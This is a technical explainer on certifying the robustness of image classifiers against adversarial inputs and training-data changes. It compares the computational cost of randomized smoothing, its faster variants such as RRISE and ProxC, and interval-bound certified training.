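# The practical cost of certifying machine learning robustness in training, testing and live prediction

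## What a robustness certificate is and when it can be computed

A robustness certificate is a proof that a machine learning model's prediction would stay the same under every change within a stated range, either to the input or to the data from which the model learned. Interest in such proofs grew out of the discovery in 2013 that image classifiers with excellent test scores can change their answer when someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. They can search for adversarial examples by attacking the model, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exist, since a better attack may succeed. A certificate proves that no attack within one stated range can change one particular prediction. Computing it takes time, and how much time is available depends on when the certifier, the procedure that looks for the proof,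 has to run.

### Robustness to changes in the input

An image classifier might take a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels and return one of ten labels, such as "car" or "airplane". Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the picture is a list of 3,072 numbers, and the classifier is a function F that assigns a label to each such list. If F returns "car" for a picture, one can ask whether the label would change if someone modified a pixel. This question appears, with much the same example, in the international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). The question has a definite mathematical answer for a given network and picture.

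The usual definition, as Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, state it, is that F is locally robust at x with radius ε if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a distance, or norm, and the choice of norm determines which changes a given radius allows. Under the ℓ∞ norm, with brightness on a scale of 0 to 255, a radius of 8 lets every one of the 3,072 values move by up to 8 levels at once. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares. A radius of 36 levels under this norm allows one value to move by 36, or all of them by about two thirds of a level each. Both norms allow too many pictures to check one by one, so the certifier has to reason about all of them together. The ℓ∞ range alone contains up to 17^3,072 distinct pictures, a number with some 3,780 digits.

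The range need not be a norm ball. ISO/IEC gives the example of every rotation of a car picture by up to 5 degrees. The guarantee is local, so it holds around that picture and gives no information about others in the dataset. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) notes that a useful classifier cannot be robust at every possible input. For example, the label has to change somewhere between cars and airplanes. The definition also doesn't require the label to be correct, so a network can robustly classify an airplane as a car.

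### Soundness, completeness and certified accuracy

C(x) = 1 means that the certifier has found a proof of robustness at x for the chosen radius, and C(x) = 0 means that it has not. A certifier is sound if C(x) = 1 implies that F is locally robust at x. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a procedure that always returns 0 is sound. It is harder to build a sound certifier that returns 1 often enough to be worth running.

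Given enough time, a complete certifier either proves robustness or finds a counterexample, which is an input within the range that gets a different label. An incomplete certifier can also stop without doing either. Mangal and colleagues therefore stress that when an incomplete certifier returns 0, an adversarial example may or may not exist.

*SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, restates soundness and completeness as error rates. It counts certifying a truly robust input as a true positive, so complete verification has no false negatives and deterministic methods have no false positives. Probabilistic methods have a small chance of a false positive. One example is randomized smoothing, which derives a certificate from a vote over many noisy copies of the input. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), another survey, reverses the labels by counting a detected violation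 as a true positive, so in its terms a sound verifier has no false negatives.

The worst-case running time of complete methods grows exponentially with the size of the network, so a time limit makes them incomplete in practice. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) allows a well-known complete verifier 45 seconds of search per query and records the outcome as "unknown" when the time runs out. Soundness can also fail in practice. Authors usually prove it on paper, but the code may still contain a bug or round a number the wrong way. Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in a language that checks the proof against the code itself, after finding both kinds of error in an earlier implementation.

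Certified accuracy puts these pieces into one figure for a whole test set. It is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and that the certifier also certifies:

certified accuracy = (number of test inputs with F(x) = the true label and C(x) = 1) ÷ (number of test inputs).

Suppose the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test pictures correctly and the certifier proves 620 of those 900 robust. Certified accuracy is then 62%. If the strongest available attack flips the label on 200 of the 900, the share of pictures on which the model is both right and robust lies between 62% and 70%. The remaining 80 correctly labeled pictures have been neither certified nor successfully attacked, and only a better certifier or a better attack can narrow the range.

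Mangal and colleagues prove that an attacker who moves inputs by at most ε cannot push a model's accuracy below its certified accuracy, when both are measured over the whole population of inputs. The proof assumes that natural inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart, and that the true label does not change within ε of a natural input. Certified accuracy on a finite test set estimates this lower bound, with the usual sampling error.

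### Robustness to changes in the training data

A prediction can also hinge on a few bad records among those from which the model learned. Let A be a learning algorithm that always produces the same model from the same dataset, and let D be the dataset at hand, so that F = A(D). Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, write M(D) for the set of all datasets that could plausibly have stood in the place of D. The prediction on x is robust to that uncertainty if

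A(D′)(x) = A(D)(x) for every D′ in M(D).

When the prediction is a number, the definition allows a tolerance. The running example is a company that uses current salaries to train a model for setting new ones, and suspects that it underpays each woman by up to $10,000. M(D) contains every version of the payroll in which each woman's salary is between the recorded figure and $10,000 above it. The model offers a new employee $73,000, while models trained on the other payrolls would offer from $68,000 to $83,000. The offer is therefore robust with a tolerance of $10,000 but not $5,000.

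M(D) can also cover measurements from a scale that is off by up to 5 grams, a minority group from which up to 20 people are missing, or poisoning, where an attacker has tampered with a stated number of records. Choosing M(D) is partly a value judgment. For example, the company could equally describe its pay gap as men being overpaid, which would give a different M(D) and possibly a different verdict on the same offer.

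Retraining on each candidate dataset is usually impractical. If ten of 10,000 yes-or-no labels may be wrong, there are about 3 × 10^33 ways to pick the ten. Neither kind of certificate can replace the other, because a proof about changes to the picture applies to a fixed trained model, however bad its data, and a proof about the data applies to a fixed picture.

### Four moments for running a certifier

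Mangal and colleagues distinguish between certification during training, after training but before deployment, and at inference, when the model processes live requests. Checks on the training data are a fourth category.

**Certified training.** A fast certifier runs inside the training loop. Its result enters the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise, so each batch of examples moves the network towards one on which that certifier succeeds. The certifier must be differentiable, meaning that the training algorithm can work out how a small change in the weights would alter the result, and quick enough to run on thousands of batches. Bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each layer can take, meets both requirements, as do limits on the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the output can change. The development team has to wait longer for training to finish.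 A failed certificate only raises the loss, and training continues. Training does not certify inputs the model has yet to receive, so someone still has to run a certifier on them later. Mangal and colleagues nonetheless consider certification most useful during training, arguing that a certifier fast enough for live use tends to give loose results on a network that was not trained for it.

**Checking the training data.** An analyst auditing a dataset can leave the check running, but a job applicant who doubts a salary offer is waiting for the result. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*, offer a procedure for each situation. The first calculates the exact worst case separately for each person. The second calculates a single range covering every model the doubtful labels could have produced, then checks each new case against it,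 which is faster but leaves more cases undecided. When a single prediction fails the check, they suggest abstaining or passing it to a second decision process. When many predictions fail, the data, the model, or both should be changed, and a later paper by Meyer and colleagues adds the option of not using machine learning for the task.

In pre-release certification, the certifier works through a fixed test set while the release team waits, and a run of hours or days may be acceptable. Engineers save time by running the fastest checks first. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for instance, discards the images that the model gets wrong, attacks the rest, and passes those that withstand the attack to a series of four verifiers. Each verifier is stronger and slower than the one before it and runs only on the images that the earlier one failed to certify. The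 last is a complete branch-and-bound search, which splits a hard case into smaller ones. Images left uncertified count against certified accuracy. If that figure is too low, the team can retrain the model, narrow its use or hold back the release. The individual proofs cover only the test images. Certified accuracy gives a statistical expectation for live inputs, but only as long as they resemble the test set.

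**Prediction-time certification.** Here the certifier runs on every live input. Mangal and colleagues describe the result as a new model built around the old one:

F⊥(x) = F(x) if C(x) = 1, and ⊥ otherwise.

The symbol ⊥ means that the system declines to answer. Every answer F⊥ gives comes with a proof that F assigns the same label to every input within ε of x. Whether this also shows that nobody tampered with x is a separate question. The person or machine that sent the request must wait for each certification attempt, and every failed attempt needs a fallback. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) sorts the fallbacks by whether they reduce quality or availability. Switching to a simpler model or hand-written rules keeps answers coming, at lower quality. Refusing access, stopping the vehicle, running a slower and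 more precise certifier, or calling a person protects quality but reduces availability. In the paper's examples, a self-driving car that cannot certify its reading of a traffic sign hands control to the driver, and an app store sends an uncertified app to a human reviewer while its developer waits. Abstaining therefore reduces quality or availability, and an attacker can try to make the system abstain more often.

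Developers can do some of the checking before deployment and the rest during operation. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a robot controller whose designers run the computationally intensive verification once, before deployment, to divide the possible inputs into a certified region and a remainder. In operation, the controller's actions go ahead unchecked for inputs in the certified region. For other inputs, a light safety check replaces any unsafe action.

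### Counting the cost

One equation is enough to compare these options:

total cost = one-off cost + N × cost per prediction,

where N is the number of predictions the model makes before someone replaces or retrains it. Certified training and pre-release certification fall under the one-off cost. Prediction-time certification falls mostly under the cost per prediction, though some certifiers straddle the line. The one that Tobler and colleagues built computes its Lipschitz bounds once and then needs only a cheap comparison for each output. The cost per prediction should include abstention. Lorenz and colleagues write the average as the cost of the model plus the abstention rate times the cost of the fallback, and where the fallback is a person, the second term can easily exceed the first.

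A higher one-off cost pays for itself if it lowers the cost per prediction and the model makes enough predictions. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025), which concerns cheaper AI agents, gives the break-even number in its simplest form:

N* = extra one-off cost ÷ saving per prediction.

Suppose a factory photographs 10,000 parts a day and wants a certificate for each verdict. It can keep its present model and pay 2 cents per picture for a slow certifier, or spend $6,000 on certified training and then pay 0.05 cents per picture for a fast one. The fast certifier saves 1.95 cents per picture, so N* is about 308,000 pictures, or 31 days of production. A factory that has to retrain every 30 days would never quite recover the money. If the fast certifier fails on two more pictures per hundred than the slow one, and a worker inspects each of those parts at 50 cents, the added cost is 1 cent per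 picture and break-even moves to 63 days. At four more failures per hundred, the added 2 cents exceed the saving and the factory never breaks even.

The equation leaves out time. Latency is the time the system takes to answer one request, and throughput is the number of requests it handles per hour. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on tracing predictions back to training data, reports cumulative running time and latency per query separately, since a method can improve one and worsen the other. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*, the standard benchmark for the speed of trained models, also separates latency from throughput. Its single-stream test sends one query at a time and measures latency, while its offline test sends all the queries at once and measures throughput. Its server test measures throughput under a latency limit, which is 15 milliseconds for one image classifier.

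Parallel hardware can raise throughput or shorten the delay for each picture. A certifier that needs 10 seconds per picture on one machine handles 360 pictures an hour. Ten machines working on separate pictures handle 3,600, but each picture still takes 10 seconds. If the work on a single picture can be divided, as when it consists of classifying thousands of noisy copies, the same ten machines might finish each picture in about one second. Both arrangements use ten machines, so the cost per picture does not fall. A strict limit on delay can raise that cost, because processors are most efficient on large batches and a system that must answer within milliseconds cannot wait for a batch to fill. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) gives this explanation for the lower throughput of systems under such limits. Throughput and price matter to a release team with a weekend to spare, but a car approaching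 a stop sign needs its certificate within a fraction of a second, whatever the certifier's price.

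## Measured cost of certifying each prediction by random sampling

Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of an input, is the usual choice when a network is too large for other certifiers, because it requires no knowledge of the network's inner workings. Each copy requires one forward pass (a single run of the network), so the compute per prediction is roughly the number of copies times the compute for one pass. Most research on speeding up the method focuses on using fewer copies.

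### From a vote to a radius

The certificate applies to a smoothed classifier g, built from the original network f. For an input x, g returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation σ) shifts every value in x. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee on which most later work relies. Suppose f gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability p, and p is above one half. An attacker who moves x by an ℓ2 distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it, and the new cloud still overlaps the old one. Of all the classifiers that would produce the same p, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. Even there, the winning label keeps a probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the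 share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. The label therefore cannot change as long as

d < σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone cannot justify a larger radius. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so their certifier estimates it:

1. Classify a few noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, to guess the winning label.
2. Classify n fresh copies, usually 100,000, and count how many receive that label.
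3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound on p. The bound may be too high with a probability of at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σ Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The result is a certificate with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, assuming exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate.

Cohen and colleagues trained their network on noisy pictures because it has to classify them well. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their best model for a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. For a radius of 3.0, the figures were 12% and 44%. On their scale, a radius of 1.0 is an ℓ2 distance of 255 brightness levels.

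### What more copies buy

Even when all n votes agree, the lower bound on p is only α^(1/n), because a label with probability p wins n times in a row with probability pⁿ. The radius therefore cannot exceed σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The table gives this maximum for α = 0.001, next to the radius for a picture on which 99% of the copies agree.

| Noisy copies (n) | Radius if all copies agree | Radius if 99% agree |
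|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 1.35σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.98σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.21σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 2.29σ |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 copies raises the largest radius that can be certified by 0.61σ, but adds only 0.08σ for the picture with 99% agreement, whose radius could not exceed 2.33σ with any number of copies. The extra 90,000 passes therefore add little to the radius unless the vote is almost unanimous. Even then, further gains require many more copies, and a radius of 4σ would take about 218,000.

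### Fast predictions and slow certificates

An operator who wants only the smoothed classifier's answer, without a radius, needs far fewer noisy copies of each picture. Cohen and colleagues wrote a separate prediction procedure, which classifies the copies and abstains if the winner's lead over the runner-up could be due to chance. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture and reached 65% accuracy. It abstained on 12% of ordinary pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who finds a small change that splits the vote almost evenly can make it abstain much more often.

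Certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds, more than 700 times as long as predicting its label. Certifying a picture from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, took 15 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet pictures, which would take about 15 hours at 110 seconds each. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculated in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 test pictures would take over 1,500 hours on one card.

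These timings are seven years old, and newer ones are scarce. Recent papers tend to report the number of passes, which does not depend on the hardware and has not changed much. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) says certification usually requires 10,000 to 100,000 passes per input, and calls this prohibitive for small devices that cannot run many passes in parallel. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) has the most useful newer timings, with 4,623 passes on a CIFAR-10 network taking 0.3 seconds. At that rate, 100,000 passes would take about 6.5 seconds, less than half the 2019 figure, though for a different network. For ImageNet, a card ten times as fast as the one from 2019 would still need 11 seconds per picture.

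### Accepting a smaller radius

The simplest way to reduce computation is to choose a smaller n, the number of copies sampled, for every picture. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, reran Cohen and colleagues' trained classifiers with between 25 and 10,000 copies of each picture. Reducing n from 10,000 to 1,000 shortened the average certified radius by 13 to 19% on CIFAR-10, depending on σ, and by 18 to 30% on ImageNet. With 100 copies, the average radius was about half as long as with 10,000 on both datasets.

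They also derived an approximation for the loss:

average radius with n copies ÷ average radius with unlimited copies ≈ 1 − 1.64 z/√n,

where z is 3.09 for a failure probability of 0.001. It predicts a loss of 16% at 1,000 copies and 51% at 100. The constant 1.64 applies when most votes are lopsided, and rises to 2 when p is spread evenly between one half and 1.

If the application requires a fixed radius, any picture whose shortened radius falls below it loses its certificate, and an average may not show these losses. For evenly spread p, Seferis and colleagues put the greatest loss of certified accuracy at z/√n, or about 10 percentage points with 1,000 copies and 31 with 100. They measured smaller losses. A system that needs a radius of 2σ cannot use 100 copies, because the largest radius they can certify is 1.50σ.

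### Choosing the number of copies for each picture

With a fixed n, an obvious case takes as many copies as a close one. Voráček calculates that 1,000 copies reduce the risk of wrongly refusing a certificate to about 2 in a billion when p is 0.5 and the required radius corresponds to 0.4, so if n is 100,000, the other 99,000 copies would add almost nothing.

In 2022, Chen and colleagues proposed choosing the sample size separately for each input. Their certifier makes a rough estimate of p from a few copies, then picks the n that should keep the loss of radius below a chosen limit. Park and colleagues tested a method of this kind on four image datasets, with a cap of 10,000 copies. Allowing a 1% loss of radius cut the average to 5,500–6,400 copies, and allowing 5% cut it to 2,200–2,400. Reported certified accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, but Park and colleagues measured it at radius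 zero, where a small loss of radius has little effect on it.

Early stopping goes further by checking the vote during sampling. An ordinary confidence bound is valid only for one sample size fixed in advance, so someone who keeps checking until the result is favourable will be wrong with probability greater than α. Horváth and colleagues (2022) therefore tried 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies in turn and gave each attempt a quarter of the permitted failure probability. Voráček replaced these fixed steps with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously with probability 1 − α. The certifier can then stop as soon as the bounds are tight enough to decide whether to certify the prediction.

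The version that needed the fewest copies uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value of p, a gambler starts with one unit and bets on the votes as they come in, at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. In a fair game, the gambler's chance of ever reaching 1,000 units is at most 1 in 1,000, so the certifier can discard a value once the gambler betting against it passes 1,000 units. When all the remaining values lie on the same side of the value needed for the required radius, the certifier can decide whether to certify that radius.

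On CIFAR-10, the betting method took an average of 531 copies to decide whether a picture was robust at radius 0.5, about 2,170 at radius 1.25 and 2,130 at radius 2. The method of Horváth and colleagues took 1,976, 3,593 and 4,623. The betting method needed 0.05 to 0.17 seconds per picture, compared with 0.13 to 0.30 for theirs. It used roughly 50 to 190 times fewer copies than the customary 100,000, with the same 0.1% failure probability. It seems the easiest saving in this section to recommend, because it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

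The certifier gives only a yes or no for one radius, and most of the saving disappears if the operator wants to know how large the certified radius is. Pinning p down to an interval 0.01 wide took about 200,000 copies per picture. The running time is also unpredictable, since a picture whose p is very close to the required value can keep the sampler running until it reaches a cap. An attacker who can find such pictures could use them to slow the system down or make it abstain.

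### Reusing votes after the model changes

Seferis and colleagues point out that a safety process may require new certificates whenever developers update the network. In 2024, Ugare and colleagues proposed a remedy that, according to Park and colleagues, reuses information across related classifiers.

If the old and new networks disagree on at most 1% of the noisy copies of a picture, then p for the new network is at most 0.01 lower than for the old one. It takes few copies to show that the disagreement rate is close to zero. If the networks agree on all of 1,000 sampled copies, the rate is below 0.7% with 99.9% confidence. An old bound of 0.95 on p then gives a new bound of 0.943, and the radius shrinks from 1.64σ to 1.58σ. The failure probabilities of the old bound and the disagreement bound add up to 0.2%. Reusing the old votes saves sampling only when the networks behave almost identically,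 as after mild compression, and earlier votes exist for the same pictures. It therefore suits a test set that a release team certifies repeatedly, but not live inputs, which have no earlier votes.

### Replacing the vote with a learned estimate

All the methods so far classify hundreds or thousands of copies when a request arrives. Park and colleagues' method, RRISE, moves this work to before deployment. They first run the ordinary vote on 10,000 copies of every training picture and store the results. Then they retrain the final layer of a copy of the network to predict the vote's outcome from the clean picture. This second network, the surrogate, needs one pass per request.

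The surrogate's estimate q of the winning label's share may be too high. To correct for this, Park and colleagues hold real votes on a separate set of calibration pictures and measure how far q exceeds the lower confidence bound on each. They then choose an offset δ that covers the excess on all but a stated fraction of the pictures, a technique known as conformal calibration. At prediction time the radius is

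σ Φ⁻¹(q − δ).

If q − δ is above one half, then with the stated probability the surrogate's label matches the one the smoothed classifier would return, and the smoothed classifier keeps that label throughout the radius.

RRISE replaces the full vote's 10,000 passes with one. In the main comparison, its reported certified accuracy on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) was 87.44%, compared with 87.63% for the full vote. The corresponding figures were 70.26% and 70.88% on CIFAR-10, 33.91% and 34.75% on CIFAR-100, and 27.43% and 27.98% on Tiny ImageNet. The largest gap was 0.84 points, on CIFAR-100.

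Almost all of the one-off computation goes into the stored votes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so 10,000 copies of each take 500 million passes. Each live query then saves 9,999 passes, so storing the votes breaks even after about 50,000 queries. In general, breaking even with a full vote of the same size takes roughly as many queries as there are training pictures. Park and colleagues accordingly report 50,000 queries for the two CIFAR datasets, 60,000 for Fashion-MNIST and 100,000 for Tiny ImageNet. They did not test the full ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training pictures and would break even near 1.3 million queries.

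Break-even comes later if the alternative is adaptive sampling, which already needs less computation. For CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues give about 210,000 queries against input-specific sample sizes and 180,000 against an early-stopping rule. They say these figures are for versions allowing a 1% loss of radius, but the figures match their tables only for the 5% versions. At 1%, the same calculation gives about 85,000 and 69,000. The higher figures are still more relevant, because the 5% versions needed much less computation and had practically the same reported accuracy. Against Voráček's yes-or-no test, which uses 531 to 2,169 copies per picture, break-even would come between about 230,000 and 940,000 queries.

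### How much the RRISE certificate guarantees

The main comparison allows each method a failure probability of 0.25, so up to one radius in four may be too large. Smoothing customarily uses 0.001. Lowering the probability from 0.25 to 0.001 with 10,000 copies shortens the average radius by only about 4%, according to the approximation by Seferis and colleagues.

Lowering the failure probability affects RRISE far more, because it requires a larger offset δ. Since q cannot exceed 1, no picture can receive a certificate once δ reaches 0.5. At a failure probability of 0.01, δ is 0.76 on CIFAR-100 and 0.66 on Tiny ImageNet, both above that limit. Yet Park and colleagues list the same certified accuracy at every failure probability they tried, which is impossible under their own definition. The most likely explanation is that the calculation left out the offset and produced something close to ordinary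 accuracy. If so, the same error affects the main comparison, and the gap of at most 0.84 points is weak evidence about certificates.

In the same tables, Park and colleagues also report the share of pictures with q − δ between 0.5 and 0.75 and the accuracy on those pictures, which allows a partial correction. When δ is above 0.25, that range contains every certified picture, so multiplying the share by the accuracy gives the certified accuracy.

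| Dataset | Certified accuracy as reported | δ at failure probability 0.25 | δ at failure probability 0.01 | Certified accuracy implied at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.4% | 0.00 | 0.28 | about 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.3% | 0.02 | 0.40 | about 55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.9% | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 27.4% | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0% |

Under a stricter standard, RRISE still performs well on the easiest dataset, but it loses about 15 points on CIFAR-10 and certifies nothing on the two harder datasets.

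The failure probability also means something different in RRISE than in ordinary smoothing. Ordinary smoothing samples fresh noise for each vote, so each vote has at most a 0.1% chance of giving a false certificate, whatever the input. With RRISE, whether a certificate is false depends mainly on which input arrives. If the surrogate is overconfident about a particular picture, it will give the same false radius every time someone submits that picture.

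An attacker can search for such pictures. The proof assumes that live inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration pictures, and deliberately altered pictures do not. The surrogate is an ordinary network that takes its input without added noise, and the proof does not limit how much a small alteration can raise q. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may fail when conditions change, and suggest monitoring and recalibration. Those measures can help with a new camera or a change of season, but they do not restore the proof for inputs chosen to fool the surrogate. RRISE therefore looks better suited to estimating robustness on unaltered inputs than to defending a live system.

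### A one-pass check that allows for altered inputs

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) addresses this weakness with a method called ProxC. ProxC adds noise to the live input once, runs the network on the result, and approves the prediction if the network's confidence is above a threshold. It sets the threshold in advance by running the full vote once on a calibration set of 200 to 500 unlabeled pictures. It guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will both have their label changed by an attacker and pass the check.

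Only the original pictures need to resemble the calibration set. The attacker may then alter each one in any way within the radius r. The proof works because the check itself contains noise, so the mathematics that limits how far an attacker can shift a vote also limits how far an attacker can raise the chance of approval. ProxC offsets that possible rise by calibrating to a stricter level than 5%, Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). With σ = 0.5, the level is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14 and 0.4% for a radius of 0.5. For a radius of 0.75 it is below 0.1%, which 500 calibration pictures are too few to establish. Zargarbashi and colleagues report no result for the basic method at that radius.

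On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, the full vote with 2,000 passes certified 70.1% of pictures, and ProxC approved 56.1%. Certified accuracy was 56.1% for the full vote and 48.5% for ProxC. The gap widens with the radius, and at 0.5 certified accuracy was 47.6% for the full vote and 28.0% for ProxC. A more thorough calibration, with 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration picture, recovers part of the loss. It raised the approval rate at radius 0.5 from 37.5% to 49.8% with a larger image model, and made approvals possible at a radius of 0.75.

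The check takes one pass, while the certification step it replaces takes 1,950. However, the system still needs the smoothed classifier's label, which takes another 50 passes, so the whole prediction takes 51 passes, about 39 times fewer than the full vote. At the speeds that Cohen and colleagues measured in 2019, 51 passes would take less than a tenth of a second. An operator can send the rejected pictures to the full vote, which restores the approval rate but raises the average to 829 passes, 2.4 times fewer than using the full vote for every picture. The pictures that passed the quick check still have only the average guarantee.

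In the tests at radius 0.14, the measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%, well within the 5% limit. That limit applies to all inputs, so if ProxC approves 56% of them, up to 9% of the approved predictions could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The rate can also be higher for particular classes. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore suggest the method for work that tolerates some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs to check with the certificate that needs more computation. They also assume that the attacker does not control which original pictures arrive, so the guarantee does not cover someone who submits only the pictures on which the check is weakest.

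## Models trained so that one pass yields a certificate

Randomized smoothing works with almost any network, but it needs hundreds or thousands of passes per certificate. Developers can avoid most of that computation by training the network so that a very simple certifier succeeds on it. One such certifier, interval bound propagation (IBP), tracks a lower and an upper limit on every neuron's value. Lipschitz certificates are even simpler, requiring only the network's scores and one constant. Both methods give proofs without smoothing's 0.1% chance of error, but the networks take longer to train and are less accurate on ordinary inputs.

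### Following intervals through a network

Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 = 1.0 and x2 = 0.5, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. Then x1 lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x2 in [0.4, 0.6]. A neuron that computes 2x1 − x2 is smallest when x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.6, and largest when x1 = 1.1 and x2 = 0.4, so its value lies in [1.2, 1.8]. Most networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This leaves [1.2, 1.8] unchanged, but for a neuron that computes x1 − 2x2, it cuts the interval from [−0.3, 0.3] to [0, 0.3].

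These intervals are exact, but combining them loses information. Let another neuron compute x1 − x2, which lies in [0.3, 0.7]. Suppose the score for "car" exceeds the score for "airplane" by

(2x1 − x2) − (x1 − x2) − 0.6.

Interval arithmetic puts this lead between 1.2 − 0.7 − 0.6 = −0.1 and 1.8 − 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.9. The lower limit is negative, so the certifier fails. But the expression simplifies to x1 − 0.6, which is always between 0.3 and 0.5, so no attack can change the label. The certifier combined the lowest value of one neuron, which requires x2 = 0.6, with the highest value of the other, which requires x2 = 0.4.

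The calculated interval is five times as wide as the true one, and the next layer starts from the wider interval. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) gives the general rule that a layer with weights W turns an interval with centre c and half-width r into one with centre Wc (plus a constant) and half-width |W|r. Because |W| contains the absolute values of the weights, effects that would cancel in the real network always add up. If each layer doubled the ratio of calculated to true width, the intervals would be 128 times too wide after seven layers.

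Computing the bounds takes one multiplication by W and one by |W| at each layer. This is about as much arithmetic as two ordinary passes, in addition to the pass that produces the label.

### Training on the intervals

A different network could obtain the same lead from a single neuron that passes on x1 and ignores x2. It would give the same answer for every input in the range, but its calculated interval would be exactly [0.3, 0.5], so the certifier would succeed. Training on interval bounds favours such weights. For each training picture, the certifier calculates the smallest possible lead of the correct label over each other label, and the loss is computed from these worst-case leads. The training algorithm can reduce the loss by increasing the leads or by narrowing the intervals.

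Training is unstable if it starts with the full range, so developers start with a range of zero and increase it gradually. In the CIFAR-10 settings that Kaulen and colleagues list for a range of 2 brightness levels, this increase took 54 to 108 of the 160 epochs (runs through the training pictures).

Weights that keep the intervals narrow also restrict what the network can learn. Newer methods loosen the restriction by adding adversarial examples. SABR, from 2023, finds an adversarial example and propagates a small box around it instead of the whole range. MTL-IBP, from 2024, mixes two losses:

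loss = α × interval loss + (1 − α) × loss on an adversarial example.

The interval loss overestimates the worst case, and the adversarial loss underestimates it. In the listed settings, α was only 0.001 to 0.002 for 2 brightness levels and 0.2 to 0.5 for 8 levels.

### Accuracy with slow and fast certifiers

Kaulen and colleagues tried 300 settings for each training method on a seven-layer network. On CIFAR-10, when each pixel value could change by up to 2 levels, one of the best MTL-IBP networks had an ordinary accuracy of 79.9% and a certified accuracy of 64.5%. Plain interval training reached 71.4% and 55.5%. At 8 levels the methods were nearly equal, with certified accuracies of about 35% and ordinary accuracies between 50% and 55%. Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on this dataset.

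The largest dataset in the study was Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. With a range of 1 level, MTL-IBP reached 39.8% ordinary and 30.7% certified accuracy. All these figures are somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of choosing settings on the test pictures. When they chose settings on separate pictures, the CIFAR-10 results were lower.

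The certified accuracies also depend on a complete verifier that could spend up to 1,000 seconds on one picture. To check their software, Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with previously published settings and used CROWN, a faster certifier that bounds neurons with straight lines instead of fixed intervals. The results for 2 levels on CIFAR-10 were quite different:

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy with CROWN |
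|---|---|---|
| Plain interval training | 67.4% | 53.2% |
| SABR | 79.7% | 46.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.0% | 50.1% |

With complete verification, the original SABR and MTL-IBP networks had certified accuracies of about 63%. The fast certifier therefore misses 13 to 17 points, and plain interval training, the oldest of the three methods, has the highest certified accuracy. Interval bounds alone would probably certify even fewer pictures for the two newer methods. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on networks that need little computation to verify, rather than keep extending time limits to certify a few more pictures.

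### The cost of interval training

Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) report in *Veriphi* that interval training took twice as long as ordinary training. The figure comes from a small project that began at a hackathon, but it is plausible given the extra arithmetic. Their accuracy results are harder to accept. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the certified share rose from 18% at a radius of 0.01 to 78% at 0.08, even though any proof for the larger radius also covers the smaller one.

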